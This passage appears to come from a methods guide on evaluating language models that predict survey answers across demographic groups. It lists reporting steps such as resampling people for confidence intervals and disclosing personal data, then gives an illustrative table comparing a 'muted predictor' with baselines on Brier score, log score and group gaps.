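8. List which group differences the model reproduces, misses and reverses, and include questions on which the groups hardly differ. If the prompts contain profiles, repeat the test with profiles from other people, as Wang, Shan and Ku recommend.
9. Compute confidence intervals by resampling whole people, and resample questions too if the claim covers new ones.
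10. Report which personal data the model received and whether a version with less data did as well.

For the muted predictor, the core of such a report would look like this:

| Measure | Muted predictor | Question's overall share | Demographic baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall distance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average group distance | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Log score | 0.551 | 0.693 | 0.325 |
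| Reliability term | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Person-level resolution | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Change after shuffling | +0.08 | 0 | +0.32 |
| Variance of forecasts | 0.01 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Gap between A and B (really 80 points) | 20 points | 0 points | 80 points |

These figures show that the model separates the two groups as well as the baseline does and gets the direction of the difference right. Its estimate of the difference is only a quarter of the actual size, which recalibration could fix.
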